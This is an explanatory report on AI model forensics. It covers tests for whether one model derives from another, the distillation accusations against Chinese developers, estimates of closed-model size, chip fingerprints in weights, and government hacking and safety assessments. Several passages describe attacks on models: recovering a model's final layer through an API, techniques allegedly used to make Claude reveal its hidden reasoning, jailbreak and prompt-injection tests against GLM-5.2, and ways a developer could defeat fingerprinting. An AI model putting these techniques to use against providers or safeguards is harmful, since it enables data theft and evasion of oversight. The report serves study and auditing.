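Stemma picks the best 40 questions and asks the suspect model each one four times, with the options in a different order each time. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original model's. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version agreed on 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen2.5-7B and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, with the first pair agreeing on 32 and the second on 21.

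The test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 672 of the pairs were unrelated. At a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, and the best rival method detected 19.4%. Part of that lead came from differences in how the models received their prompts. When every model got plain text without chat formatting, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best rival 81.6%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because 1% of the unrelated pairs is only about seven pairs, and the same models appear in many of the unrelated pairs.

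Stemma needs only text from the suspect model but needs token probabilities from the original. Outsiders can therefore use it to look for descendants of an open-weight model, but usually not of a closed one. It also assumes that nobody has trained the suspect model to change its answers to such questions. The benchmark groups fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and distillation together, so a high score does not show which one took place. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against basing an accusation on the score alone.

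An auditor who knows the order of the original model's training data can run a test with an exact false-positive rate for whether a suspect model derives from it. Developers normally shuffle the data before training, and a model tends to remember later examples slightly better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) check whether the suspect model also predicts the later examples better. Because the order was random, a model with no connection to that training run would do so only by chance.

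The test calculates Spearman's rank correlation, r, between each example's place in the order and its log-likelihood under the suspect. As in membership inference, subtracting the score under an unrelated model reduces the noise. The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but many examples make it detectable. For n examples, the number of standard errors above zero is roughly

r × √n

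A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples is only 1 standard error from zero, which often happens by chance. Over a million examples, the same correlation is 10 standard errors from zero and would almost never be a coincidence.

The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 models fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families. Three of those six were small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test can also work when the service returns only text, though the results are noisier. Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed a version for published text, such as social media posts, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens or a partial repeat of the original training.

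Their test also revealed an error in official documentation. EleutherAI describes the widely used model pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. But the model's predictions correlated with the order of the training text in the ordinary version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Few outsiders can run the test, because hardly any developers publish their training data, let alone its order. The team suggests that a secretive developer could reveal the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A positive result also links the suspect model only to a data order, which several models can share. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of several sizes on data in the same order, so the test alone cannot show which size a descendant came from.

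| Method | What it tests | Needed from the original | Needed from the suspect | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Whether two services give the same spread of answers | Many sampled answers | Many sampled answers | Median of 77.4% for altered models | Set by the auditor, 5% in simulations |
| LLMmap | Which known model is closest | Answers for a database | Answers to fixed prompts | 95% of tests on substituted endpoints | 3%, from three honest endpoints |
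| Stemma | Whether the models are related | Token probabilities | 160 short answers | 87.8% | 1% |
| Training order | Whether the suspect derives from a training run | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or many answers | p ≤ 10⁻⁸ for all but six of 40-odd models | Known exactly |

ZEN, a tool from Georgia Tech, needs to read the memory of the computer running a model, although its makers also describe it as working on "black-box" models. In a test, it identified the open-source origin of all 21 models. An investigator who has seized or bought a device could use it, but a customer using a model over the internet could not.

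### Why distillation is hard to prove

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs but inherits none of its weights, so weight fingerprints show no relationship. Two models may give similar answers because one developer trained on the other's outputs, because both developers used a dataset written by a third model, or because both collected the same web pages, many of which now contain text written by models. A model that calls itself Claude might have learned to do so even if its developer never sent a request to Anthropic.

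Providers could watermark their models' answers to help detect whether another model was trained on them. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked answers picks up a trace of the watermark. When they had that model's weights, they could detect the trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Without a watermark, the best evidence is a record of the developer collecting the answers. Some developers publish one in a technical paper. Otherwise it may exist only in the developer's files and the server logs of the company whose model produced the answers.

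### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It cited shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of requests across DeepSeek's accounts, and said request metadata had let it trace the accounts to specific researchers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also said the three companies had got around its ban on use in China through services that resell access. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, and Axios (2026) noted that OpenAI had made similar complaints.

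Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives the total number of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
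| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the totals are not a ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

Most of these companies allegedly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer, because it is valuable training data. Claude normally returns a summary of its reasoning along with a coded reference to the full text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and had Claude convert them back into the original reasoning. Alibaba allegedly used a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning in the answer.

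All of this depends on Anthropic's private records. Anthropic published totals and descriptions of the techniques, but outsiders cannot examine the logs or check which company was behind an account. Attribution is difficult because many customers can share one reseller. Anthropic reports that some accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Logs are also better evidence that answers were collected than that a model was trained on them. Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's answers, but it has not published material that would let anyone confirm this. It might know if Alibaba's engineers used Claude to work on their training code, and it says they used Claude for AI research. Anthropic also competes with these companies. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books, which is relevant to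 whether its complaint is consistent but doesn't affect whether it is true.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. companies' AI models, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware. The advisory also calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

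According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests. Such details could come only from the American companies' logs or from intelligence work, neither of which the public can inspect. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report, but Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the two sources may not be independent.

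Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported the results in November. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

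Anyone can look up these papers, which makes them the strongest public evidence that Chinese developers have trained models on American ones. The papers openly describe research with OpenAI's models, so they don't support the more serious allegations that developers used fake accounts or took hidden reasoning from Claude. Distillation is legal and common, as Reuters noted, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In the government documents, officials encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to use American models.

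Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The Chinese government has replied more clearly than the companies. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that in July the White House alleged Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Alibaba's 2025 paper contradicts this broad denial. Alibaba did not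 respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The White House's claim about Kimi K3 also lacks public evidence. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's activity mentions its Opus models but not Fable. The only company Anthropic describes there as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which it says gave up.

### Requests routed to Claude

Anthropic separately alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. That would mislead customers and expose their data even if neither company trained on the answers. Anthropic says both also saved answers for training, which would be distillation. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its customers' conversations through Claude for training data but did not show them Claude's answers.

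Outsiders could have tested for the alleged routing at the time. Kimi K2.5 and several DeepSeek models are open-weight, so an auditor could run the weights and compare their answers with those from the official service. But an ordinary audit might have missed DeepSeek's alleged routing. Anthropic says DeepSeek selected people using its models through outside programming tools such as Claude Code, and forwarded only some of their requests. If so, an auditor who sent test questions directly to DeepSeek would have received genuine DeepSeek answers.

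Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, cited a report that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over the routing. The article includes no reply from either company. It also treats the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot as customers' requests, but Anthropic gave that number as the total for Moonshot's distillation. Anthropic's only specific count of forwarded customer requests was almost 300,000 over ten days.

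## How large is the model, and what hardware produced it?

Anyone can count the weights of an open-weight model from its files. Outsiders have to estimate the number for closed models, since OpenAI, Google and several other large developers don't disclose it. Customers care about size because larger models cost more to run. Researchers need to know the size to judge whether one model outperforms another because of a better method or only because it has more weights.

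The hardware that produced a model is usually harder to determine than the model's size, even with the weights. But in November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found traces of particular Nvidia chips in open-weight models from four Chinese companies. The United States requires a licence to export those chips to China, and nobody has reported such a licence.

### The width of a closed model

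A language model ends each prediction by scoring every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 tokens or more. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens:

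- score 1 = h₁
- score 2 = 2h₁ + h₂
- score 3 = h₂

Whatever h₁ and h₂ are, score 3 equals score 2 minus twice score 1. Someone who plotted many sets of scores in three dimensions would see that they all lie on a plane, and could conclude that the width is 2. For a real model, the outsider collects more sets of scores than the likely width, arranges them in a matrix, and counts the singular values clearly above zero.

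In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's API to find the widths of three commercial models. The API returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. By pushing one token after another into the top few, the team could work out the full set of scores. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, and with it their widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. In the same month, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently published an estimate of about 4,096 for that model.

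Carlini's team had warned the companies in advance. OpenAI stopped users from combining the two features, and Google also changed its service, so the method is now mostly of historical interest.

Even an exact width doesn't determine a model's size. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

weights ≈ 12 × number of layers × width²

A model with a width of 4,096 has an estimated 6.4 billion weights if it has 32 layers and 16 billion if it has 80. A mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, can have more weights at the same width and depth. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, but about 47 billion weights.

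### Speed and price

A chip has to read a model's active weights from memory to generate a token, so the speed of a service puts a limit on how many there can be:

active weights ≤ bytes read per second / (tokens per second × bytes per weight)

Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If a service running on them writes 100 tokens per second and stores each weight in one byte, the model has at most 270 billion active weights. At half a byte per weight, the limit is 540 billion. An outsider usually doesn't know how many chips the service uses or how it stores the weights. Some services also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which makes them faster than this calculation allows. Price is a looser guide to size, because it includes a profit margin and companies sometimes sell at a loss.

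In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI used reasoning like this to estimate about 200 billion weights for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A paper co-written by Microsoft researchers that month listed 200 billion for GPT-4o and 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also as estimates. The two Claude figures differ by more than a factor of two, which is roughly in line with Li (2026), who in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more.

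### What the model has memorised

Li's own method relies on obscure facts. A model can't work out the year a university was founded from other facts, so it has to store the year. Earlier experiments suggest that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per weight, so a model with more weights should be able to answer more obscure questions.

Li prepared 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Some ask when an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of work, such as a paper or a system. Li gave the questions to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, then fitted a line relating the share of correct answers to the logarithm of the model's size. To check the line, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from a line fitted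 to the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

The storage limit explains why the method should work, but the size estimates come entirely from comparison with open models. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store, so even 1,311 such facts would need only about 12,000 bits, or 6,000 weights. The estimates depend on the assumption that a closed developer's data and training methods are not very different from those behind the open models. Testing the method by leaving out one model at a time may also make it look better than it is, because close relatives of the omitted model stay in the comparison.

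Li found no clear improvement over time in how well models of the same size recall obscure facts, which supports using one line relating score to size for both old and new models. Reasoning tests can't be used to estimate size because small recent models can match much larger old ones. For mixtures of experts, the total number of weights predicted the factual recall score better than the number of active weights did. Speed depends more on active weights, so size estimates based on recall and speed can differ without either being wrong.

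Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models on famous texts instead. A developer can hardly avoid collecting *Alice in Wonderland*, often many times over, so Nikolić assumes that every large model has had roughly the same exposure to it. The tester gives the model fragments of different lengths and records how often it predicts the next word correctly. Nikolić repeats this for many texts and also subtracts each model's accuracy on obscure works, to separate memorisation from general skill at predicting text. This gives hundreds of measurements per model. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combines them into one number, z, chosen to vary as much as possible between models. The size estimate is then

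size = A × e^(B × z)

where A and B come from open models of known size. Because of the exponential, a small error in z multiplies the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that z = 1 corresponds to 7 billion weights and z = 2 to 70 billion. A z of 1.5 then means 22 billion, and an error of 0.2 in z changes any estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

A second test compares two models and decides whether one is larger. Nikolić takes the higher of the two results as a lower bound on the model's size. The bounds held for all 16 mixtures of experts in the study, but they are not guaranteed. About one in ten of the second test's "larger" verdicts was wrong on ordinary models, and because Nikolić takes the higher result, an overestimate from either test makes the bound too high. With no failures in 16 models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

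Carlini's team could check their width estimates with OpenAI, but no developer seems to have confirmed an estimate based on speed, price or recall for a leading closed model. The evidence for these methods therefore comes almost entirely from open models. Such estimates still get reprinted as facts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for example, lists GPT-5.4 at about 2 trillion weights and credits Li, though it does call the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate. Given Li's margin of a factor of three either way, the real number could be anywhere from about 700 billion to 6 trillion. All the models Li used to fit the line were also smaller than 2 trillion weights.

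Readers can easily mistake a reprinted estimate for a leak. In 2023 a paper by Microsoft researchers listed GPT-3.5 Turbo as having 20 billion parameters, and many people assumed this was inside information because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. The researchers withdrew the paper and said that the number came from a *Forbes* article and that they had no direct knowledge of it.

### How a chip leaves traces in the weights

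Pretraining begins with random weights, but the computer generates them by a fixed procedure from a single number, the seed. In PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, the same seed and settings give the same weights every time on a given chip. DePue's method, described in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, works because the weights also depend on the chip.

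To fill billions of weights quickly, a chip divides the job among many threads, each with its own sequence of random numbers. A simplified example shows what happens if one chip has three threads, A, B and C, and another has a fourth, D:

| Position in the weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
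| Chip with four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Thread A produces the same numbers on both chips, but after the third position the numbers land in different places. Anyone who knows the seed and can still see the starting weights can therefore tell how many threads the chip used.

On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch uses up to 2,048 threads for each processor core, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the H100 SXM, H200 and H800, from the older Hopper generation, have 132 cores each and so use 270,336 threads. In the newer Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The method can't distinguish chips with the same number of cores.

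Training changes most weights, but some keep their starting values almost exactly. The clearest examples are the embeddings of tokens that never came up in training, the same rows that researchers use to find odd tokens. Other weights keep only a faint correlation with their starting values. DePue used both kinds:

1. For each possible seed and number of threads, a program generates the starting weights and measures how well they correlate with the published ones.
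2. It keeps the combination that matches best. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations in all.
3. DePue then tests the winning combination, without adjusting it, on weights that the search did not use.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives separate evidence that seeds can be recovered. In a series of neural-network tasks, an AI model called Astra recovered seeds from weights that training had left unchanged. In two cases it tried several million seeds per second and found the right one after 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion attempts. In another task, it reversed the slight shrinking that training had applied at each of 392 steps to otherwise unchanged weights. Uniform shrinking would have little effect on DePue's search, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change a correlation.

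### Why the matches are not luck

A search through trillions of combinations will find some that match well by accident. DePue measures each match in sigmas, the number of standard deviations above the average for unrelated numbers. Unrelated numbers exceed 7.3 sigma about once in 7 trillion comparisons, so a search of 6 trillion combinations should produce roughly one result that high even if none is correct. DePue puts the highest chance result at about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious.

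The strongest match for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test DePue reported reached 20 sigma. The search would have had to try more than 10⁵²⁰ combinations to produce a 49-sigma match by chance.

Such high values are possible because even a weak correlation becomes highly significant when measured over many weights, as in the test that uses the order of the training data. A correlation of 0.05 over a million weights gives 50 sigma.

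This rules out luck as a reasonable explanation, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in DePue's account of how chips leave traces. That account can be tested on models whose hardware is already known. DePue found 24 models whose developers had stated their hardware, and the fingerprint matched the stated hardware every time. The most useful case is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, because Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of training and the weights match a chip with 152 cores.

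DePue also tried to recreate the starting weights on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 running ordinary PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit, as Antipov reported in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026). An H100 could not reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3. These tests are the strongest evidence in the study, because it is hard to see how a wrong seed or thread count could produce hundreds of exact matches.

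### The six models

The change from Hopper to Blackwell appears at all four companies:

| Company | Latest earlier model read as Hopper | Models read as Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
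| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models may come from only five training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests K3.1-Pro could be K3 with further training. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, another Moonshot model, are Hopper-era, but a small part matches a B200 or B300, so a fingerprint from one part of a model doesn't always apply to the rest.

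DePue found that the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper rather than Blackwell. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model.

### What the fingerprint leaves open

AMD's MI300X could also have produced these patterns. A user can configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that the chip then fills the weights in the same order as Nvidia's Blackwell. To tell the two apart, DePue looked for starting values that come out slightly differently on Nvidia and AMD chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 377 such values. Owen reports that 363 matched Nvidia, none matched AMD, and 14 matched neither.

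The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is a little weaker for the four models with the 152-core pattern, because 152 is exactly half of the 304 units in AMD's MI300X and so a less arbitrary setting than 148. Using AMD wouldn't have avoided the export rules, because the United States also restricts sales of the MI300X to China.

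A larger uncertainty is whether the companies trained the models on the chips that generated the starting weights. They could have generated the weights on one machine and moved them to another for training. The 24 known cases suggest that developers usually do both on the same kind of chip, which makes this less likely. But developers who disclose their hardware may not be typical, and a company using restricted chips has a reason to be less open.

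The weights contain nothing about where the chips were. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, and China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quoted an investor as saying that US rules governed where a chip was shipped, not who used it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the US government has since issued a new rule, on 19 November, and *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that the new rules would curb Chinese access to overseas data centres. All six models came out before 19 November. DePue therefore says that the findings do not establish whether anyone violated export controls.

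Other evidence about how Chinese companies get the chips is much less specific. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the US government said in July that Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. Either would leave the same fingerprint in Kimi K3. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argue from trade statistics that large numbers of restricted chips reach China. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Ordinary servers account for some of that gap, and trade figures can't link a shipment to a particular model. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not reply to the publication's request for comment, while Nvidia said it had seen no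 evidence of such smuggling and called the idea far-fetched.

DePue was less careful when announcing the result on X. The post, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. In the study, DePue wrote that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the use of Blackwell for training, but also described the six models as appearing "Blackwell-trained". Tom's Hardware understandably mentioned training in its headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

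DePue published code and selected rows of weights for five models, including DeepSeek-V3 (Jones, 2026, *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*), so anyone with the right chip can rerun the comparisons. Repeating the full search would take far more computing power. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet, and none of the four companies appears to have responded publicly to the study. Now that the method is public, a developer could defeat much of it by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or by overwriting unused rows before release.

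### Estimating the number of chips

DePue also estimated how many chips each training run needed. The estimates assume that the companies did train on the chips identified by the fingerprint. They use a standard formula:

chips = (6 × active weights × training tokens) / (chip speed × utilisation × time)

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training run achieves. DePue assumed it was 35%.

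DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek disclosed the model's size and hardware. Its technical report gives 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion training tokens, and 2,048 H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on those chips. An H800 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

- Operations needed: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴
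- Operations per chip per second at 35% utilisation: 0.35 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁴
- Chip-hours: 3.29 × 10²⁴ / (3.46 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 2.64 million
- Chips, for a run of 54 days: about 2,030

The result is within 1% of the true number, partly because the inputs were so good. DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours imply a utilisation of almost exactly 35%, so the calculation doesn't show that 35% is right for another company or a newer chip. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the H800's maximum speed is twice as high. Using that speed with 35% utilisation would have given an estimate of only about 1,000 chips.

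The estimated number of chips depends just as much on the length of the run. The formula gives chip-hours, so an outsider has to guess how long the run lasted to get a number of chips. Unemployment Labs gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, which fits a run of roughly six to eight weeks. DePue assumed two to three months for most of the Blackwell models, which would have given only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips for DeepSeek-V3.

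| Blackwell chips needed for | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The wide ranges are more reliable than the best estimates. A few days after the study came out, Antipov estimated about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 12,000 for all five runs. The best estimates now on DePue's page add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. At DePue's price of about $70,000 per chip, those chips would cost $460 million to $650 million, although renting them for a run of two or three months would have cost much less.

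## What can the model do, and what was it trained to do?

A model's size and hardware give only a rough idea of its abilities, and developers tend to publish results for the abilities they want to advertise. When the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it reported scores for programming, mathematics and science, but none for hacking, how well the model resists attempts to hijack it while it works, or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests.

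Within about a week, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had each evaluated what the model could do, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Government laboratories later ran larger tests.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with three American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published it about three weeks after the model came out. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

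| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

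ExploitBench gives a model 41 flawed versions of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes each flaw. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

CAISI also combined results from many tests into a single scale, using a method from the design of school exams. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

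p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The published charts rescale the scores so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI then looked for the American model with the closest score, which was GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) for hacking.

People often use such comparisons to claim that one country's models are a certain number of months behind another's, but the number depends on the tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long ones. It therefore put the gap at four to seven months.

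To test GLM-5.2's safety, CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused in up to 300 turns of work. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have given a badly misleading picture of its refusals. GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

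GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. CAISI then used a program that kept devising new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attacker's goal and one route of attack.

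CAISI is not neutral, because its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems and working for American dominance of international standards. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in NIST's press release that "American AI dominates". However, the GLM-5.2 assessment includes results favorable to the model, and anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and repeat the public tests. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot verify those scores.

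### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, a figure that Shen (2026) also reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, running arbitrary code, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

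The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems, not that it can attack a typical company.

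Z.ai was more open about its next model. In August 2026 it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's latest assessment of a Chinese open-weight model followed on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

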